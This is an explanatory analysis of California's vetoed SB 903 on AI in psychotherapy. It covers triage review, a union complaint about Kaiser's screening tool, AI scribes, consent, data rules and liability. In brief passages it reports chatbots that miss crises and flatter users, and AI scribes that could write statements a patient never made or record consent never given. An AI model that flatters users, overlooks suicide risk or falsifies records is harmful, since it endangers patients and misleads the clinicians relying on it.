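The delay caused by clinician review could matter more than the hours it takes. Unless a clinic had someone on duty at night, a patient who finished the questionnaire at 11 p.m. would have waited until morning for any recommendation, including an urgent one.

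### The union's argument

The National Union of Healthcare Workers regarded triage as the most pressing part of the bill. Eichert told CalMatters that health care companies have adopted AI fastest in intake, triage and screening, and that they were using it there "without guardrails". He added that many behavioral health provider groups already advertise that they use AI in triage, a use he said SB 903 would have covered.

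He gave no figures for this, and the union has a stake in the matter. CalMatters described the union's goal as reasserting the place of practitioners in work that algorithms are taking over. But his basic claim that such tools are already in use is hard to doubt, because TechNet and the hospitals, which opposed the bill, also said the tools were already helping patients.

The union's case for a human reviewer also differs from the case against therapy chatbots, because someone who dislikes a chatbot's advice can close the app. A patient whose health plan sends them to self-help may not realize that software made the decision, or that a clinician might have decided differently. A wrong referral is also harder to notice, because a patient who doesn't get an appointment doesn't meet the clinician who could have corrected it.

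### The complaint against Kaiser Permanente

The union's main example was Kaiser Permanente, the health care company. By August 2026 the union had filed a complaint with state regulators about Kaiser's e-visit screening tool, which evaluates patients who think they may have anxiety or depression.

According to the complaint, as reported by CalMatters, patients answer a multiple-choice questionnaire, and the tool "automatically and instantaneously generates care ..." from their answers. The union argued that the recommendations appear too quickly for a licensed professional to have read the answers. It alleged that this puts patients at risk and violates state law.

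Kaiser denied that the tool uses AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or "determine medical necessity". State regulators were investigating in August, and CalMatters reported no findings.

If the tool's recommendation appears instantly, the union is right to infer that nobody has reviewed that patient's answers first. But the speed doesn't indicate whether Kaiser's clinicians wrote the rules the tool follows or check its recommendations afterward.

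Kaiser's denial also covers only three uses of AI, which leaves open whether the tool uses AI for anything else. Kaiser doesn't dispute that patients receive recommendations before a clinician has seen their answers. The union regards a referral pathway as a clinical decision, but Kaiser may not.

CalMatters wrote that it wasn't clear whether SB 903 would have applied to the tool. Eichert didn't know either. He said the tool was "in a black box" because Kaiser would not explain how it worked.

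Much of the doubt comes from the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, which covers systems that "infer" from their input how to generate an output. A model trained on data from past patients does that. A program that adds up a score and sends everyone above 20 to an urgent appointment only follows instructions, so it probably isn't AI under the definition. If Kaiser's tool works that way, SB 903 would not have restricted it, even if no clinician looked at a patient's answers. If the tool uses AI to choose the pathway, the final text would almost certainly have required a clinician to approve the choice, whether or not Kaiser calls it a clinical decision.

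This distinction is awkward because a simple program that wrongly sends a patient to self-help does as much harm as a complex one. The rule could also have encouraged health plans to choose crude cutoffs over more accurate models, since the cutoffs would not have needed approval.

Existing law may apply more broadly. In his January 2025 advisory, Attorney General Rob Bonta warned that using "AI or other automated decision tools" to make decisions about patients' treatment may violate California's ban on the practice of medicine by corporations. That wording could cover Kaiser's tool whether or not it uses AI. The union's complaint also relies on existing law, so the veto of SB 903 did not resolve it.

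SB 903 would also have been difficult to enforce against a company like Kaiser. In its analysis of the July text, the Board of Behavioral Sciences wrote that it was unclear who would have jurisdiction over employers in cases that involved no particular license holder. The August amendments settled how the state would choose a board, but all of the boards were accustomed to disciplining individual clinicians.

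### What follows from the shortage of clinicians

Both sides based their arguments on the shortage of therapists. The figure from Padilla's office, that nearly a third of Californians live in underserved areas, is compatible with Boykin's claim that every county has a shortage, since a county can be short of therapists overall and still have neighborhoods with plenty. Neither includes how many more clinicians the state needs, how long patients wait, or what share of clinicians' time goes to intake, all of which are needed to estimate the burden of the review rule.

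Boykin argued that, given the shortage, the state should not use clinicians' time to check software. The argument is strong if the reviewers would otherwise be treating patients. It is weaker if clinics could give the work to trainees and interns, as the bill allowed, though clinicians would still have to supervise them.

But faster triage doesn't create more therapists. If a clinic has a two-month waiting list, software that assesses a new patient in one minute instead of one week mostly moves that patient into the next queue sooner. It shortens the wait for treatment only if it frees clinicians to treat more people, or if it steers some people away from therapy. (It can also put the right people first, which helps them but makes others wait longer.)

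Triage software probably saves the most clinician time, and poses the greatest risk, when it steers people away from appointments. Many people with mild symptoms would do well with self-help, which would leave more appointments for others. But the shortage of clinicians makes mistakes more dangerous, because a patient wrongly sent to self-help may have no family doctor or school counselor who would notice that they are getting worse.

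The shortage is one of several obstacles to care. The Assembly privacy committee's staff cited a study in which nearly half of US adults with mental health needs reported barriers that included cost, stigma and scarce resources. Faster screening doesn't lower the price of therapy, but an online questionnaire might help someone who is too ashamed to call a clinic.

SB 903 treated the AI's recommendations alike. A more selective rule could have eased the conflict by letting AI book urgent appointments immediately and requiring a clinician's approval only before AI sent someone to self-help or ended the process. If the software in the earlier example sent 60 of its 200 patients to self-help, reviewing only those would take three hours instead of ten. But the rule would still have missed the patient who scored 16 and was waiting in the ordinary therapy queue, so it would have needed an exception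 for anyone who mentioned suicide.

### Does automated triage shorten waits or miss serious cases?

The legislative debate offered very little evidence on either question. Boykin said the tools help patients reach care faster, and the union said they put patients at risk, but neither cited a study in public statements. The Assembly committees' analyses cited research on therapy chatbots but none on automated triage. The review of clinicians' views that Senate staff quoted in April lists patient screening among the tasks researchers have studied, with early intervention as a possible benefit and inappropriate treatment recommendations as a possible risk. It doesn't indicate how common either is.

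The Stanford-led safety audit of chatbots provides some indirect evidence that an AI interviewer relying on open conversation could miss hints of suicidal thoughts, as some of those chatbots did. A fixed questionnaire is less likely to miss them because it asks about suicide directly, but it depends on the patient answering honestly.

Even fairly accurate software would miss some people. Suppose that ten of the clinic's 200 daily patients need urgent help, and that the software correctly flags 90 percent of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 190. The urgent list would then have 28 names, nine of whom really are urgent, and one urgent patient would be among the 172 whom the software didn't flag. (These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones.)

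A clinician could check the 28 flagged patients in less than an hour and a half, but would not find the one urgent patient the software missed. Finding that patient requires reading the other 172 results too, which takes more than eight and a half hours, and the clinician might still overlook them. Over a year of working days, though, the software would miss about 250 people in urgent need at this one clinic. Whether full review is worth it depends on how many of them clinicians would catch, and how many other patients would come to harm because clinicians had less time for treatment.

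Clinicians also make mistakes, especially when they are tired or rushed, so the software's errors matter mainly in comparison with theirs. A useful trial would randomly assign clinics to human triage, AI triage, or AI triage with review, then compare waiting times and the number of emergencies each method missed. Without such evidence, the union's fear and Boykin's hope are both plausible, and the case for review is strongest for the decisions that are hardest to reverse.

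### The limit on detecting emotions

The bill also restricted the use of AI to detect "emotions or mental states". The January text banned this outright, and the ban remained until July 2, when Padilla made such detection, along with triage, subject to clinician review.

The bill never defined either term. They could cover software that detects a flat tone of voice, analyzes a patient's face during a video session, or scans messages between appointments for signs of despair. Such tools warrant caution because people express feelings differently, and a therapist might trust a machine's confident reading over what the patient says. But supporters gave neither these reasons nor any others for this limit in the letters that legislative staff quoted.

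It is also hard to say who objected to the emotion clause. The committee staff who warned about triage in June quoted both the emotion and triage clauses and attributed the concerns about them to the same unnamed stakeholders. The hospital and medical associations are likely candidates because they had proposed striking provisions from that part of the bill, but their published letters don't mention emotions.

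Whoever opposed the flat ban had a good case, because it would have prohibited some safety features. If a patient writes "I can't do this anymore" in a clinic's messaging app at 2 a.m., software that alerts a therapist has detected a mental state, so the clinic could not have used it under the June text. SB 243's duties toward suicidal users depend on the same kind of detection. Padilla probably didn't intend this. In his statement for the July 1 hearing, he described the bill as stopping AI from "independently" detecting emotions, although its text had no such qualification.

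The July amendment mostly solved the problem, but clinician review is hard to apply to emotion detection because a clinician can't review a detection before the software makes it. The rule makes sense only if the clinician approves the monitoring in advance or checks each alert before anyone acts on it. The messaging app could easily meet the second condition, since the purpose of its alert is to get a therapist to read the message. A chatbot that adjusts its tone whenever a patient sounds upset could meet only the first.

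## AI notes, recordings and responsibility for the tools

SB 903 left clinicians free to use AI for most of their paperwork, including notes. They would have needed a patient's consent only if AI recorded or transcribed what the patient said.

One popular tool is the ambient scribe, which listens to a session, picks out the clinically important parts and drafts a note. The therapist edits and signs the draft before adding it to the patient's record, according to an April analysis by Senate business committee staff that CalMatters reproduces. The staff thought such tools could give therapists more time with patients and perhaps let them see more people. For example, a scribe that saved ten minutes after each of six daily sessions would free an hour, enough time for one more patient.

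In the letters that legislative staff quoted, nobody objected to AI notes themselves. Some opponents wanted clinicians to have much more freedom. Teladoc Health argued in April that licensed providers should decide which tools are clinically appropriate. The telehealth group ATA Action objected to limiting clinicians to "background support functions" when AI could also help with patient check-ins and online journals. The July amendments addressed much of this objection by letting clinicians approve such tools.

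The bill was less clear about how carefully a therapist had to check a note. In May, the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences suggested that Padilla consider requiring a licensed professional to review every kind of supplementary support. He required review only for AI that analyzes a patient's progress. A professional also had to approve any diagnosis or treatment plan that AI generated, and progress notes often include these. The bill did not expressly require anyone to check the rest of the note, such as the patient's account of their week.

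### Asking a patient for consent

Under the final text of SB 903, reproduced by GovBuddy, a therapist who wanted to use an AI scribe in a new patient's first session would have had to tell the patient, aloud or in writing, that AI would be involved and what that specific tool was for. Saying "This software will record our conversation and draft my notes" would probably have been enough.

The patient or a legally authorized representative would then have had to consent explicitly and voluntarily, and the therapist would have had to document that consent. The patient could withdraw it later.

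A company could not treat closing, muting, pausing or hovering over something on a screen as agreement. Agreement obtained by deception didn't count, and neither did accepting general terms of use. The bill included no reason for excluding terms of use, but a likely one is that someone who accepts twenty pages of terms to book an appointment probably hasn't noticed a sentence about recording.

Padilla relaxed this exclusion in June. The April version excluded any broad document that mixed a description of AI with "other unrelated information". The later versions excluded such a document only if the other information was unrelated to medical privacy, so a clinic could probably have put the request for consent in its privacy form, which many patients sign without reading. In May, staff of the Medical Board of California praised the consent requirement but thought the list of things that didn't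 count as consent was unclear and might be difficult to enforce.

Under the bill, a patient who refused consent would not have given up "any of their rights to care". A health plan could not have withheld therapy it owed a member because of the refusal. The protection would have been weaker in private practice, where a new patient may have no right to be seen by a particular therapist. The bill also didn't require anyone to delete recordings made before a patient withdrew consent.

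The Senate business committee's staff wrote that using scribes already requires a patient's explicit consent. If so, the bill would mainly have added a duty to explain the tool's purpose, a rule that accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent, and protection for people who refuse. The California Consortium of Addiction Programs and Professionals welcomed the consent rule because it "preserves client autonomy". ATA Action complained that the bill did not require informed consent, although the April text required it for recordings. The group may have wanted consent to replace some of the restrictions on other uses.

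The Board of Behavioral Sciences asked Padilla to require written consent, which would give patients, therapists and regulators a clear record if a dispute arose. He kept spoken consent as an option. Spoken consent is easier for someone in distress or on the phone, but it leaves the therapist in control of the evidence. If an AI scribe drafts the record, it could log consent that the patient never gave.

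Some supporters described a stricter consent rule than the one in the bill. In a letter printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), the psychologists' and family therapists' associations wrote that patients would have to consent to any administrative or supplementary use of AI. By August, the Board of Behavioral Sciences' staff had concluded that the consent rule covered only recording and transcribing.

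This limit would have mattered to the client who complained to that board that a therapist had used AI for notes without permission. SB 903 would have required the therapist to get consent if the software had recorded the session, but not if the therapist had typed a summary into it afterward.

### Selling therapy data and training models on it

Private details can also be exposed without a recording. The same board said another therapist accidentally pasted a client's identifying information into an AI tool. SB 903 left such cases to the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, and would have required the use of AI in psychotherapy records to comply with that law.

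That act already covers health care providers, health plans and many software companies. According to the Medical Board of California, they generally may not intentionally share, sell or otherwise use medical information for anything that isn't necessary for a patient's care. The main exceptions are uses that the patient expressly authorizes or that the law requires or allows.

The April version of SB 903 went much further, prohibiting companies from sharing, selling, storing or training models on "any data obtained from psychotherapy", according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026). Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company from storing a therapist's electronic records, even though another part of the bill let AI maintain them. TechNet and CalChamber argued that the ban was hard to reconcile with HIPAA and the state's confidentiality act.

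In June, Padilla limited the ban to uses "inconsistent with any applicable law". This solved the storage problem, but the ban then covered only what other laws already forbade. In practice, it would mainly have let the licensing boards enforce those laws under SB 903 as well.

The April version of the bill would have barred a company from training its scribe on a session even if the patient agreed. The final text would have allowed this if the patient expressly authorized it and no other law prohibited it. Consent to a recording for the therapist's notes would probably not have been enough, because training is a different purpose.

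Oakland Privacy supported the bill in April, when it contained the flat ban, and was still listed as a supporter after the veto. The legislative analyses don't quote the group's reasons, so its continued support doesn't show what it thought of the weaker rule.

Privacy advocates had good reason to want a broader rule, because this one covered only data "obtained from psychotherapy". Someone might tell ChatGPT everything they would tell a therapist, but OpenAI could argue that the conversation wasn't psychotherapy. The rule would have helped therapists' patients most, and a confidentiality law already protected them.

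### Who answers for a tool

From April on, the bill divided responsibility between clinicians and their employers. Padilla changed that division in July and added an important protection in August.

| Version | If the therapist chose the tool | If the employer required or authorized it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 and June 8 | The therapist answers for lawful deployment and clinically appropriate use | The employer answers for lawful deployment and for directing the therapist to comply; the therapist answers for clinically appropriate use |
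| July 2 | The therapist answers for lawful and clinically appropriate use, including by people they supervise | The therapist has the same duty, and the employer keeps its own |
| August 21 | The same | The same, but a therapist is safe from discipline under the act for faults beyond their control in a tool the employer required |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the July change so that everyone would be responsible for their own conduct and that of the people they supervised. Therapists using an employer's tool already had to use it in a clinically appropriate way, and the new wording added a general duty to make sure that their use complied with the act.

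That was reasonable for a therapist who ignored the employer's instructions, but hard on one whose employer had bought software that couldn't comply. Such a therapist might have had no way to turn off a recorder after a patient refused consent. The August amendment protected therapists from discipline if their employer had "expressly or effectively" required them to use the tool and the violation resulted "solely" from something in it that they couldn't control. It did not cover tools that an employer merely allowed. The union's members had a lot to gain from this protection, though the legislative analyses don't record who asked for it.

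### A false statement in an AI-drafted note

Suppose a clinic requires its therapists to use an AI scribe. A patient says their suicidal thoughts haven't gone away, but the scribe writes that they have. The therapist signs the note without reading it, and a colleague relies on it the following week.

The mistake alone might not have violated SB 903, which set no accuracy standard for notes. But a statement about suicide risk is arguably an assessment result, which a professional had to review and approve, and signing a note without reading it hardly counts as a review. Signing it unread would probably also have broken the therapist's duty to use AI in a clinically appropriate way, which was in every version of the bill from April on.

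The August protection would probably not have helped the therapist. The clinic required the scribe, but the therapist could have read and corrected the draft, so the violation didn't result solely from the software. If the scribe had filed its notes automatically and blocked corrections, the therapist would have had a strong defense, and the clinic would have had to answer for deploying a tool that its staff couldn't use lawfully.

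A more difficult case is a clinic that lets therapists edit notes but schedules patients so tightly that they have no time to do it. A crowded schedule isn't a feature of the software, so the therapist might still have faced discipline for a problem that was largely the employer's fault. A board could have argued that the clinic had failed to direct its staff to comply, but the boards have little power over an employer that doesn't hold a license.

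The protection applied only to discipline under SB 903 and did not prevent a malpractice suit or discipline under a board's ordinary standards. The bill also gave the maker of an AI scribe no specific duty to keep false statements out of notes, although the maker is probably in the best position to reduce such errors.

### What psychiatrists think of AI in their own work

Supporters and legislative staff cited a survey of psychiatrists that the American Psychiatric Association published in April 2026. The Assembly privacy committee's staff reported that over a quarter of the members surveyed used AI to help with clinical notes, their most common use of it. Senator Steve Padilla's office reported that 80 percent were "very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals don't have adequate training in AI".

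Neither account gives the number of respondents, the response rate or the full questions, so it's hard to tell how well the results represent the association's members. The 80 percent figure also combines two levels of concern. It is about mental health professionals in general, so it could include psychiatrists who felt well trained themselves but worried about colleagues. The association's headline mentioned both optimism and concern, but Padilla's office reported only the concern.

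The survey doesn't show whether psychiatrists supported SB 903, but its result about training raises a problem for the bill. Padilla relied on clinicians to review AI output without requiring them to learn about AI. Psychiatrists who don't know that an AI scribe can write fluent sentences the patient never said may not check for them.

Therapists and counselors may also see AI differently from psychiatrists. In the NBC New York survey, counselors were the more pessimistic group.

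### The union's case against replacing therapists

Ilana Marcucci-Morris is a therapist for Kaiser Permanente in Northern California and a member of the National Union of Healthcare Workers. When the Senate passed SB 903 in May, she said that she and her colleagues had "already seen cases where AI is recommending the wrong type of treatment". She argued that the bill would protect patients by setting clear and reasonable standards.

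Padilla's office published her statement without details of the cases or a response from Kaiser. Her account is consistent with the union's complaint about Kaiser's screening tool, but it comes from the same side of that dispute. It still deserves some weight because therapists see the patients affected by bad recommendations.

The union wanted to protect patients and to stop AI from taking over therapists' work. Padilla shared that second aim, writing that AI algorithms "are not fit to take over the jobs of human therapists". Assembly staff, in an analysis that CalMatters reproduces, also reported fears that AI could displace medical professionals, harming both workers and patients. Keeping work with therapists also protects patients if a therapist would catch the software's mistakes, but the two aims conflict if the software does a task equally well and frees the therapist to treat someone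 else.

As a labor law, SB 903 would have been fairly weak. It didn't limit layoffs, set minimum staffing levels or give workers a say in which tools their employers bought. It would have protected jobs indirectly, by requiring a licensed professional's approval for many clinical tasks. It would also have let employers automate notes and billing, so fewer therapists could have handled the same number of patients. But so many Californians are short of care that employers could instead have used the time saved to treat more people.

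Unions well outside the mental health professions also backed the bill, including the California Conference of Machinists. They may have cared more about setting a precedent for keeping a human in charge of work that AI could do than about therapy itself.

### Were the professions protecting their market?

None of the opposing letters that legislative staff quoted accused therapists of using the bill to keep out competitors, though the accusation would have been easy to make. Two of the co-sponsors represent people who earn their living from therapy, and the advertising ban applied to good and bad chatbots alike, which a profession protecting its market might also want.

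The associations answered that licensing protects patients because a licensed therapist has to answer to a board. Scott Parker, chief executive of the California Psychological Association, said in May that the state needed safeguards to ensure technology "enhances, rather than replaces, the therapeutic relationship". A profession with something to gain might say the same, so what the sponsors were willing to give up is better evidence of their motives.

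In June, Padilla dropped the rule against unlicensed human counselors, who compete with therapists more directly than chatbots do, but the associations kept supporting the bill. They also accepted an exemption that would have let FDA-cleared chatbots treat patients without a therapist's approval. Many therapists also have little need for more clients. The Senate business committee's staff cited an American Psychological Association finding that 60 percent of psychologists could not accept new patients.

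Therapists may still be motivated by self-interest, since they could reasonably worry about cheaper competition in ten years. But a financial motive wouldn't make their safety argument wrong, and the PTA and children's advocates supported the same bill with no obvious stake in the price of therapy.

### Why the licensing boards disagreed

The Board of Behavioral Sciences voted on May 8 to support SB 903 if Padilla amended it. The board shared the bill's aim and had supported AB 489 the year before, so it mostly asked for changes that would make the new rules workable. Padilla added educational psychologists and social work interns to the list of licensed professionals, as the board had asked, and clarified which uses of AI the bill allowed. He did not adopt written consent, and he did not settle the board's question about jurisdiction until August.

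Besides wanting a stricter bill, the board suggested that Padilla consider explicitly allowing apps that help clients practice cognitive behavioral skills between sessions under a licensed professional's supervision. Its staff doubted that the July version had done this, although many such apps would probably have been allowed with a clinician's approval.

The Medical Board's staff were less certain that the bill was needed. In their May analysis, they praised its consent and data rules but called the ban on detecting emotions unclear and possibly unnecessary. They also doubted that enough time had passed to judge the Illinois law Padilla had modeled it on. They recommended no position, and suggested that the board could ask Padilla to exempt physicians if members thought the rules unsuitable for medicine. The board stayed neutral. Neither of its analyses gives the members' reasons, but the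 staff's doubts are a likely explanation.

Psychotherapy is central to most of the professions the Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses, while the Medical Board regulates physicians of every specialty. State medical law lets physicians use AI as a tool and doesn't specifically require them to tell patients about it. SB 903 would have given psychiatrists duties that a cardiologist using the same AI scribe would not have had.

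That can't be the whole explanation, because the Osteopathic Medical Board also regulates physicians in many specialties, yet it supported the bill. The legislative analyses list its support but not its reasons.

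## Why the governor vetoed the bill and how each side responded

Newsom gave two main reasons for vetoing SB 903. He thought it defined psychotherapy services so broadly that it would cover general-purpose AI systems, and he objected to requiring licensed professionals to directly approve routine screening decisions. He also invited lawmakers to keep working on the problem. In Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the physician Azra Bihorac interpreted this as an opening to protect clinicians' judgment without the bill's full set of requirements.

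Both objections are about how Padilla wrote the bill, so Newsom could hold them and still agree with the co-sponsors that chatbots miss crises and flatter their users, and that no licensing board oversees them.

### Who had made the same arguments

The objection about general-purpose AI has no close match in the critics' published letters. In April, TechNet and CalChamber had complained that the definition of therapeutic communication was too broad, but they were worried about journaling and goal-tracking tools that clinicians use with patients. The Medical Board had questioned the definition of psychotherapy, but its example was prescribing medication.

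The bill's rule for anyone who "provides or facilitates" psychotherapy services could support Newsom's reading. If someone had told ChatGPT about a week of sleepless, euphoric nights and it had replied that this sounded like mania, a licensing board could have argued that OpenAI had provided a diagnosis without a clinician's approval. OpenAI would have answered that it offers a general assistant and that the bill's stated purpose was to protect people "seeking psychotherapy services". OpenAI would probably have won, but a cautious company might have made its chatbot avoid the subject, which would have been a loss for users with nobody else to ask.

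Padilla could have prevented this dispute by adding one sentence to exclude systems that nobody offers for mental health treatment. The narrower definition the Medical Board suggested would have been a worse solution because it required a trained professional to take part. A company could have argued that its chatbot isn't a trained professional, so the chatbot never provided psychotherapy and the advertising ban didn't apply.

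The screening objection is easier to trace because it resembles both Robert Boykin of TechNet's complaint about a "clinician bottleneck" and the hospital and medical associations' argument. After the August amendments, the bill would have let AI score a questionnaire alone, but decisions based on the score would still have needed a clinician.

The two sides disagreed, more or less, about whether such decisions are routine. Suggesting a self-help course seems routine when someone has slept badly before an exam but not when they have just reported suicidal thoughts, and the bill had one rule for both cases.

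Newsom also seems to have assumed that a clinician would have to approve each decision separately, which the bill did not specify. His objection would have been much weaker if a clinician could have approved a screening tool once, in advance, but he would have had to sign the bill before knowing whether the licensing boards would allow that.

Newsom did accept the supporters' main principle, that a professional's judgment should come first. When the bill passed, Benjamin Eichert of the National Union of Healthcare Workers said it would keep "a trained therapist's judgment, not an algorithm's output" at the foundation of care. But the hospitals and doctors also said they wanted to protect clinicians' judgment, so Newsom could accept the principle without accepting the union's way of enforcing it.

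### The campaign in September

On August 31, the day the bill passed, its co-sponsors began asking Newsom to sign it. Le Ondra Clark Harvey of the California Behavioral Health Association urged him to do so in a statement published by Senator Steve Padilla's office. Scott Parker of the California Psychological Association argued that a chatbot can't provide the judgment, accountability and human connection that psychotherapy requires.

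The same announcement made the bill sound broader than it was. It began by saying that SB 903 would prohibit AI from "providing or advertising" therapy, but the final text banned only advertising therapy or purporting to offer it. *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*, in the trade publication Becker's Behavioral Health, repeated the broader description. There is no sign that this influenced Newsom, but it was unlikely to reassure a governor worried about the bill's breadth.

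Unions probably had more leverage than the professional associations. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions wanted Newsom to sign nine AI bills and said his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. One of the vetoed bills was very likely AB 2575, which concerned clinicians who override AI, and the other may have been SB 903.

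All seven registered opponents of SB 903 had formally asked only for amendments, so the veto gave them more than they requested. That doesn't show that their lobbying caused the veto, and Newsom's other decisions make lobbying alone a less convincing explanation. The California Hospital Association (2026), which had opposed SB 903 through a coalition, was also fighting SB 947 and SB 951 in May, but Newsom signed both. SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, and SB 951 concerns notice to workers displaced by technology.

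Newsom vetoed SB 903 as too broad on the same day he signed SB 947, another AI bill that had drawn a similar objection. CalChamber, a leading business group, headed the opposition to SB 947 and complained of its "overly broad definitions", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Legislators had narrowed SB 947 in May, which may have made it easier to sign. Newsom may also have found limits on firing workers by algorithm easier to accept than limits on tools that help patients reach care.

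### How people responded to the veto

Padilla and the four co-sponsors seem to have said little or nothing in public about the veto. Labor leaders responded to Newsom's AI decisions as a whole, mostly with approval. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, which had supported SB 903, told Johnson that she was glad Newsom was "starting to lead on this issue". But she added that the state still needed to regulate AI in health care and require people to oversee it. She didn't name SB 903 in those remarks, though its review rule was meant to provide human oversight.

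Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called it "a historic day in California". Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, called the decisions a big win but was unhappy about the vetoes. Her hoarse voice had caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. Her experience shows why someone might distrust AI that claims to detect emotions, although SB 903's limit on emotion detection concerned psychotherapy and triage and would probably not have covered a tool for grading phone staff.

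The opponents had reasons to welcome the veto. TechNet's members kept the freedom to automate screening decisions, and telehealth companies avoided a rule about therapeutic conversations that would have applied to them more than to most. Hospitals and doctors had argued that existing law already prohibited AI psychotherapy, and the veto meant the state would continue to rely on that law.

The more important decision for families had come three weeks earlier, on September 10, when Newsom signed SB 1119, one of the two children's chatbot bills connected with Maria Raine's visit to the capitol in April. SB 1119 addresses what she says went wrong for her son much more closely than SB 903 does.

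Bihorac's response is the most detailed from a clinician. The day before the veto, Bihorac had written about SB 903 alongside an article by Joshua Sharfstein on the conditions under which AI agents should enter medicine. Those conditions include the people around the technology and the patients it serves, and must hold up under the ordinary pressures of a clinic. Bihorac thinks this helps explain why judgment is hard to protect by law. It is easy to write a rule requiring a clinician's approval, but a clinician with a full waiting room may not have time to review properly before approving.

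### What California enacted instead

Newsom announced several other AI laws on the day of the veto. In health care, they let doctors and other licensed providers use their own judgment when AI informs a patient's care, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a summary of his announcement.

The most relevant bill is Mia Bonta's AB 1979, which protects clinicians' independent judgment and bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for license holders. It also applies California's medical confidentiality law to health care chatbots, Bihorac reports.

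The table compares SB 903 with what applies after the veto, including older laws.

| SB 903's rule | What applies instead |
|---|---|
| No offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots | AB 489 forbids suggesting that a licensed person provides the care, but openly labeled "AI therapy" remains a gray area |
| Clinician approval for AI diagnoses, treatment plans and therapeutic decisions | AB 1979 bars AI from independently performing licensed functions |
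| Clinician approval or FDA permission for therapeutic conversations | The same bar, plus the notice that AB 3030 requires on some AI messages |
| Clinician approval for triage | The same bar, if triage counts as a licensed function |
| Clinician approval for detecting emotions | Apparently no specific rule |
| Informed consent to AI recording | Existing consent rules, without SB 903's duty to explain what the tool is for |
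| Confidentiality of therapy data | The existing confidentiality law, which AB 1979 extends to health care chatbots |
| Protection from discipline for faults in an employer's tool | Apparently no equivalent |

AB 1979 is weaker than SB 903 on approval, because a clinic's software can probably still send a new patient to self-help before a clinician reviews the case, unless that counts as a licensed function. The union and Kaiser already disagree about whether a referral pathway is a clinical decision, so under AB 1979 they may well continue the dispute by arguing over whether it is a licensed function.

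AB 1979 probably does more for privacy than SB 903 would have. SB 903's data rule added little to existing law and covered only data from psychotherapy. Extending the confidentiality law to health care chatbots could protect someone who confides in a mental health app and never sees a therapist. It is less likely to help someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot's maker can argue that the product doesn't offer health care.

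The bar on AI performing licensed functions could matter most for therapy chatbots. Psychotherapy is a licensed function, so a regulator could apply the bar to a company that sells a chatbot directly to the public. That could go further than SB 903's advertising ban, which a company could have avoided by changing its marketing. But AB 1979's duty to protect judgment falls on health facilities, clinics and group practices, and a court could decide that the rest of the law also applies only to them.

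Newsom also signed SB 503, which requires developers and users of health care AI to identify, document and reduce certain risks of bias, and requires users to keep monitoring for them. The law could cover a triage tool that underestimates how urgently some groups of patients need help, perhaps because those patients describe depression as headaches or tiredness. SB 903 had no rule about bias, and a clinician who approved each result separately might miss a pattern across hundreds of patients.

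### SB 1119 and young users

SB 1119 works quite differently from SB 903. According to WilmerHale, it protects minors who use companion chatbots and requires operators to undergo independent child safety audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent or guardian can sue on the child's behalf. None of the other AI and privacy bills that WilmerHale reviewed created a new right to sue.

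SB 903's central ban depended on what a company claimed about its chatbot, whereas SB 1119's protections depend on the user's age. If ChatGPT meets the definition of a companion chatbot, SB 1119 could protect a 16-year-old who talks to it about suicide, whether or not OpenAI calls it a therapist. The bill would not protect a 19-year-old having the same conversation, although many young adults also talk to chatbots about their problems.

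The audits address another weakness of SB 903, which encouraged testing only through the FDA exemption. OpenAI's own 2025 results show how much a chatbot's responses to people in crisis can improve between versions, and an independent auditor can check whether such improvements are real. Audits will help less if operators update their chatbots much more often than anyone audits them.

The right to sue is also stronger than anything in SB 903, which left enforcement to boards with little power over technology companies. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. In a case like the Raines', the family would have to show that the operator broke one of SB 1119's rules and that this caused the harm. The cause could be very hard to prove when a teenager had other troubles.

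### The veto of AB 2575

AB 2575 would have protected clinicians who override software that recommends diagnoses or treatments, and it addressed who is responsible when they don't override it. Newsom vetoed it on the same day as SB 903. Bihorac reports that he objected to AB 2575's rules against retaliation because they would have made the state Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise.

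This is a reasonable concern. If a hospital fires a nurse for ignoring an AI warning about sepsis, it will say that the nurse's decision was dangerous. The commissioner could hardly decide whether the firing was retaliation without judging whether the nurse was right. Lawmakers could solve the problem by having a licensing board advise on the clinical question, though that would slow each case.

A separate part of AB 2575 would have limited defendants' ability to argue in lawsuits that the clinician should have overridden an AI recommendation that harmed a patient. According to Bihorac, Newsom's message didn't discuss this part, so his opinion of it is unknown.

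Bihorac concludes that California has strengthened the principle that judgment stays with the clinician but has not enacted the proposed protections for clinicians who disagree with an algorithm. Bihorac worries about a clinician who has to resist a system that their employer "has purchased, integrated, and encouraged everyone to use". Even if the law gives that clinician the final decision, the employer can still make it unpleasant to decide against the software.

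That criticism fits the veto of AB 2575 better than the veto of SB 903. SB 903 would have given some power to a therapist at a clinic that uses AI to choose treatments, because the software's recommendations would have needed a licensed professional's approval. But a manager could have given the review to a more agreeable colleague, or complained that the therapist was too slow. The bill would have protected therapists from discipline under the act for software faults they couldn't control, but not from an employer who disliked how often they rejected the software's recommendations.

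### What remains unregulated

The biggest gap is for adults who use a therapy chatbot without a clinician. For example, a 30-year-old with depression might pay for an app that calls itself an AI therapist and states clearly that it is software. AB 489 applies to the app, and so does SB 243 if the app is a companion chatbot. AB 1979 probably protects the user's data, and the FDA may have authority over the app if its maker claims to treat depression. But California has no rule written specifically to stop the company from selling the app as therapy, and none of these state laws requires the company to show that the app works.

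That user could still complain to a licensing board that the company is practicing without a license. The hospital and medical associations thought such a complaint should succeed. Whether they were right matters more after the veto, because licensing law is now the main state obstacle to selling chatbot treatment to adults.

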